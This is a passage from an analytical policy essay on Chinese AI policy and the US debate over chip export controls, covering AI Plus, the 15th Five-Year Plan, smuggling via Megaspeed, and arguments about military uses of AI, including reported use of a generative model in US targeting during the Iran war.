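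The paper is also a rare case of Schaefer putting her name to criticism of US policy. She and Triolo wrote that further controls on Chinese chipmakers would make it harder to agree on AI governance, and that no international agreement would work without China. They based this partly on the view that Chinese companies were developing frontier models for commercial markets.

### AI Plus and the new Five-Year Plan

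Triolo and Schaefer had also expected Beijing to launch a programme called AI Plus, modelled on the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015. On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the full directive, which sets out how to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* (2025) explains the programme mainly by demography. People over 60 make up about 22% of China's population, a share that will reach 32.5% by 2035, so the country needs more output from fewer workers. The State Council did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and Trivium's analysts concluded that Beijing cared more about getting AI used everywhere than about beating the United States to AGI. They did not rule out secret or military research on AGI, and added that Beijing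 might well adopt the term later because its technology officials tend to follow global fashions.

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides policy to 2030, includes a promise to "explore" paths to AGI. In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Schaefer took the cautious verb to suggest that Beijing was not convinced that scaling up today's methods was the only way to reach AGI. One verb is thin evidence for that reading, and she offered it only as a possibility.

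The planners also promised "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology, without saying what these were. Schaefer looked for clues in an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's central school, which cited American and European chip subsidies as examples of unconventional policy. She inferred that Chinese officials should feel free to move faster and use more tools. She also noted that no official document had ordered a huge new subsidy programme. Such an article is decent evidence of what officials may now propose, but it does not show that anyone has approved the money.

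DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) includes comments from both analysts. Schaefer focused on Beijing's efforts to get more out of existing computers. Beijing wants to pool computing power nationally, stop local governments from building unneeded data centres, and move organisations onto shared cloud services, which about 28% use in China, compared with 60% in the United States. She argued that Beijing is doing this because it can do little more to speed up chip engineering but can reduce waste. Triolo was more struck by the plan's ambition. He called AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation and pointed to the money behind it, with some banks aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%.

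In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes programmes like AI Plus as "call-and-response", in which leaders announce a priority and local officials and companies rush to act on it in the hope of promotion or profit. The State Council wants AI devices and applications to reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but Sheehan thinks these vague targets matter less than the signal that AI adoption is a priority. He worries that the response will be weak. Local governments are short of cash, and private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Adopting AI in a factory is also much harder than adopting a payment app in a restaurant.

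Trivium China added that state-owned companies, which are supposed to lead, are poorly prepared. In a 2022 survey, only 4.5% of their executives said digital upgrades were meeting expectations. The funding problem had eased somewhat by early 2026, when Triolo listed a series of IPOs by Chinese AI and chip companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax. Fitting AI into old factories is still a problem.

Triolo's firm, DGA Group, advised clients on the same programme in *China’s AI Plus Plan Highlights Role of Government* (2025). It told them to expect demand from government buyers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, and warned foreign companies that Chinese products might replace theirs.

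### Control since 2025

Beijing was tightening some rules even as it promoted AI. The CAC issued labelling rules in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Companies must mark AI-generated material with a visible label and a hidden one in the file. Companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu and the video platform Douyin added labels or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

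Singer and Sheehan saw the labelling rules as an early sign that Beijing was tightening control again. They think Chinese leaders relax control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, China had a weak economy and lagging AI companies, so regulators eased off. DeepSeek's success then restored the leaders' confidence, but the economy stayed weak, and Singer and Sheehan were unsure which would affect regulation more.

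Their theory predicts when the balance should shift, which Triolo and Schaefer mostly do not try to do. But it is based on only four periods since 2017, and the evidence from 2025 is mixed. The labelling rules took effect six days after the State Council published the AI Plus directive. Labels are also a small burden on companies compared with a ban, so regulators did not have to choose between control and growth. The State Council also said in the directive that it would adjust the algorithm registry to monitor AI applications.

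The Five-Year Plan makes "trigger-based regulation" an official term. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who also wrote for the DigiChina forum, explains that officials let a new technology spread, then step in quickly once it causes concrete harm. She says China has treated generative AI this way, and admits that the sudden swings can frighten investors.

Triolo thinks officials' idea of harm is changing. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in AI policy it has mostly referred to public order and acceptable content. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he found researchers and institutes paying far more attention to dangerous capabilities and loss of human control, and he called President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety "groundbreaking". Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended and wrote another part of the same report, heard from people close to the regulators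 that safety still meant information control. AI companies told him they treated safety as compliance.

Triolo and Graylin are partly describing different people. Triolo focuses largely on research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests advanced models. He acknowledges that little public evidence shows the laboratory can demand a company's model before release, or that its findings affect official approval. His evidence shows that Chinese experts are taking the risks of these models more seriously, but Graylin's is the better guide to what regulators currently enforce.

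The newest question is whether Beijing will let foreigners keep downloading its best models. Developers told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing weights. Yet officials were reportedly considering the export limits that Schaefer discussed on Trivium's podcast that month. Kristy Loke, who also contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, thought a blanket ban unlikely because openness had become central to Xi's AI strategy. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects the most powerful models to be withdrawn from free download. Hengesbaugh noted in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that the minister of state security called in September for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI.

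Officials who imposed export limits would be trying to keep valuable technology away from rivals, as Washington has been trying to do with chips. This would be a third aim, separate from controlling content and helping Chinese companies, because the limits would not stop a chatbot in Beijing from giving a forbidden answer and would hurt developers that increasingly earn their money abroad.

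## Where security-focused analysts disagree

Most security-focused analysts accept that export controls cost American companies money, but they disagree with Triolo about where China's drive for self-reliance came from, whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI, what the United States gains by selling older chips, and how seriously to take the military risk.

### Whether self-reliance came first

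Triolo argues that the 2022 controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, counters in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that Beijing had already been trying to replace foreign tools for years. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In September 2015, a technical roadmap for "Made in China 2025" set targets for Chinese firms to supply half the tools for 90–32 nm production before 2020 and 30% of those for 20–14 nm before 2025, and to build their own EUV lithography machines before 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the controls.

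Allen also collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very quickly after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, which is evidence against the idea that the controls set off the boom. He suggests that the early controls, from 2018 to 2020, made Chinese officials and chipmakers more interested in local tools but left toolmakers free to hire American experts and buy American components. The later rules cut off that help when interest was already close to its peak. Allen calls this explanation plausible but unproven. Chinese factories were also stockpiling foreign machines, which may have reduced their need for domestic ones, and his figures omit Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries.

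Some of Allen's evidence supports Triolo's case. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, although no significant US control applied to it yet. Allen says YMTC acted out of fear of what Washington might do next. In April 2018 the United States had cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips, which he describes as a turning point for Xi Jinping and for Chinese executives. He considers these reactions strong evidence that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies want local tools more. Beijing's policy was older than the American controls, but the threat of controls seems to have persuaded companies to act on it.

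Allen adds, however, that wanting domestic tools doesn't mean China can make them. By his count, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023. The research firm Bernstein put the figure at about 15%.

Those numbers predate YMTC's all-Chinese production line and Beijing's informal demand that new factories buy half their tools at home. So far, Triolo's account of how Chinese chipmakers changed their buying has held up better than Allen's suggestion that the 2022 rule held toolmakers back. Allen is more convincing when he argues that Beijing would have pushed for self-reliance anyway. China came to dominate both solar cells and the machines that make them, even though the United States had put no export controls on those machines.

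Triolo and Allen also disagree about the three big American toolmakers. Triolo expects the controls to cripple them, but Allen found that their combined revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). He thinks this is most likely because Chinese customers were buying before new rules came in, so the figures are weak evidence about the companies' future.

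Allen's data also show a drawback of the controls that Triolo could have cited. In 2021 the three companies' equipment sales to China were worth 1.6 times all US exports of such equipment to China. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1, because the companies were shipping more from factories in other countries. The American firms kept the revenue, but some of the production moved abroad. Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits, so Washington should tighten the controls.

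The RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the US government, supported Allen's study. RAND has no sales to lose in China, but its close work with the government may make it more inclined than a chip company to put security first.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Triolo asks supporters of the controls what exactly these measures have slowed. He and Schaefer partly answered that question in their 2024 paper, where they described computing power in China as scarce and costly. Schaefer has not said publicly whether that shortage made the controls worthwhile.

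The shortage has lasted. Sam Bresnick (2026), a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania, that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year. He says that amounts to less than 1% of the computing capacity its US competitors will produce. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

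However, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is evidence that the chip can run a finished model, which is easier than training one.

Triolo can still point out that Chinese labs keep releasing better models, but many of those models depended on American hardware. Bresnick notes that DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance and Alibaba train theirs on advanced US chips in other countries. A good Chinese model may therefore show that the controls didn't keep US chips from Chinese labs, not that chips matter less than Washington thought. Renting those chips abroad was legal until November 2026, so there has been no real test of how Chinese AI would fare without them.

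Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates what such a test might show by comparing the computing capacity installed in the United States with the capacity available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad, under two policies. Under the first, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. Under the second, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

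| US computing capacity as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production disappoints | 2030, if it expands successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese chip production does not depend on US policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every case. But Triolo believes that Chinese production succeeds because of strict controls. If he were entirely right, strict enforcement would lead to the bottom right figure and deals with Beijing to the middle figure in the row above, both of which are 5. Strict enforcement would then have gained the United States nothing by 2030, although the US lead in 2027 would have been much larger. The case for strict enforcement therefore depends heavily on how much Beijing's efforts respond to US policy and how valuable a temporary lead is.

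Rhodium thinks Washington will probably do neither consistently, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

### Selling older chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that older American chips should compete abroad if the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Supporters of such sales hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. Triolo's sliding scale would allow even more sales, though he justifies them less by this dependence than by the revenue they provide for American research.

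Emily Harding of CSIS objected to the dependence argument in a Bloomberg interview in late November. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), she said some policymakers felt misled by it because Chinese firms had obtained leading technology and were now both using and copying it. There is good evidence that they are using it. Copying is a weaker objection to selling chips, because Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing, and SMIC's engineers cannot learn to raise their yields just by taking apart a TSMC-made chip.

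Copying is a bigger risk with chipmaking tools than with chips. Allen asks readers to imagine the United States selling nuclear submarines to China. Beijing would buy them, take them apart to learn how they work and keep funding its own shipyards. Allen admits the example is extreme, but he also cites Chinese firms' aggressive reverse engineering of the Western chipmaking tools they buy. This is a serious problem for Triolo's argument, because he wants to relax the controls on tools as well as chips.

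Bresnick objects that Beijing decides which Chinese companies can depend on American chips. Officials have told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. They have reportedly told AI labs to use Chinese chips for running models, while considering whether to allow the H200 for advanced research. When Bresnick wrote in June, they had not yet approved any H200 imports. On this evidence, American sales would take little business from Huawei and mostly supply what Huawei cannot. That badly weakens the dependence argument. It weakens the revenue argument less, since Nvidia still earns money on any chip it sells, though only as much as Beijing allows.

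By the time Huang testified, a scandal had made his case much harder to argue. In October the New York Times reported that he had developed a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed, and that US intelligence agencies had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that China denied trying to ensnare him. He resigned on 12 November and was back in the job less than two weeks later, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026). On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

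The movement of chips matters more to this debate than the relationship. Nvidia had long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. At the hearing, Huang said he now believed smugglers were bringing in computers containing those chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

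In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how quickly Megaspeed grew. The company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no customers, then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because on paper Megaspeed was a Singaporean company. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 23 November, along with six other Southeast Asian organisations. The listing apparently did not cut Megaspeed off. McGuire discusses reports that other Nvidia customers went on supplying it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

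McGuire says the hearings were mainly meant to find out how many chips reached China, and that Huang could not or would not say. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of China's recent progress came from smuggled hardware.

The affair is strong evidence that Chinese companies want American chips and that enforcement was poor, but it does not show whether legal sales of older chips would hold Huawei back. It also raises a practical difficulty for Triolo, who wants officials to stop chasing old chips and guard the newest ones. Guarding even those requires knowing who ends up with them, which Huang told senators is hard because the final users are often not his customers.

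In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026), Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF reached a conclusion close to Triolo's. He argued for targeted enforcement because sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and benefit their Chinese competitors. But Washington is moving the other way. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said the affair had made tighter controls more likely in both Congress and the White House, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass several measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. SMIC relies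 on this kind of machine for its 7 nm chips, so the bill is almost the reverse of what Triolo proposes for chipmaking tools.

### Military use

Triolo wrote in early 2026 that there was no evidence any military had gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. Bresnick's evidence on the Chinese military comes from his centre's study of thousands of public procurement documents. The documents show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has asked for drone swarms that coordinate attacks, algorithms for targeting satellites, and software that helps commanders make decisions. He thinks the PLA may want such software partly to make up for inexperienced officers.

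He describes two ways American chips help the PLA. The PLA seeks them for its own systems, probably through distributors, since he found no sign that US companies supply it. It also adopts models that Chinese developers train on American chips, and DeepSeek's name appears repeatedly in the documents. The developers may well be aiming at commercial markets, as Triolo and Schaefer wrote in 2024, but the PLA can still use their models.

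Procurement documents show what officers want, but reveal much less about what they have or whether it works. Many of the requests are for short projects with small budgets, which suggests the PLA is still finding out what is useful. Bresnick also concedes that some applications, especially those that recognise objects in images, do not need advanced chips. His evidence supports the claim that American chips help the PLA, but does not show that the chips give it a decisive capability.

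The Iran war of 2026 is a better test of what AI can do in combat, though the military using it was American. Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's generative model Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

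Choosing and striking targets at that speed is a major capability, and a generative model was reportedly part of the system, so Triolo's claim has been harder to defend since the war. It could still be correct, because nobody has shown publicly how much Claude added to Maven's older software, and a faster system can also make mistakes faster.

Codebreaking may be the more serious challenge to Triolo's claim. On 2 December, the day before Huang testified, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to adopt newer encryption sooner because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. McGuire presents the warning as a sign of what is at stake in chip smuggling. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said the public faced no immediate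 threat. No military is known to have used these weaknesses, so Triolo's statement may still be literally true. But a government that could read its rivals' secret messages would have a very large advantage, and few security officials would want to wait for proof that one had done so.

### How much proof to ask for

These disputes stem from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Triolo wants evidence that export controls bring a security gain that outweighs the harms he can already point to, such as lost sales, stronger Chinese toolmakers and China's controls on rare earths. His opponents are willing to accept some harm now to reduce a later danger they cannot measure.

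A policy could work well and still fail Triolo's test, because the main benefit of a successful control is that China did not build something, or built it later, and that is almost impossible to demonstrate. The insurance argument sets no limit on what Washington should give up, since a sufficiently frightening danger can justify almost any sacrifice.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon people expect the danger. Rhodium links the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think this could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, which would make the next few years the most important. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers. Huang describes recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. If Anthropic is right, a twelvefold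 lead in computing power in 2027 could justify a great deal of harm to American toolmakers in the 2030s, but the slower harms Triolo describes become much more important if progress is more gradual.

The two sides are closer on what controls can achieve. Bresnick supports stricter ones but calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". Charles Wessner of CSIS agrees that they can delay China, but argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that they cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. An earlier report from CSIS, where Allen and Harding also work, went further. *Balancing the Ledger* called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow Chinese chipmaking "a hypothesis—nothing more".

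Working for business clients does not determine an analyst's position either. Rhodium sells research commercially, yet it treats strict enforcement as a serious option and says that any coherent policy must first stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank known for defending free markets, accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

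Schaefer has not publicly taken a side on whether selling older chips would hold back Huawei, or on whether the PLA's use of AI justifies the controls. The criticism of controls that she and Triolo signed in 2024 was narrower and concerned AI governance.
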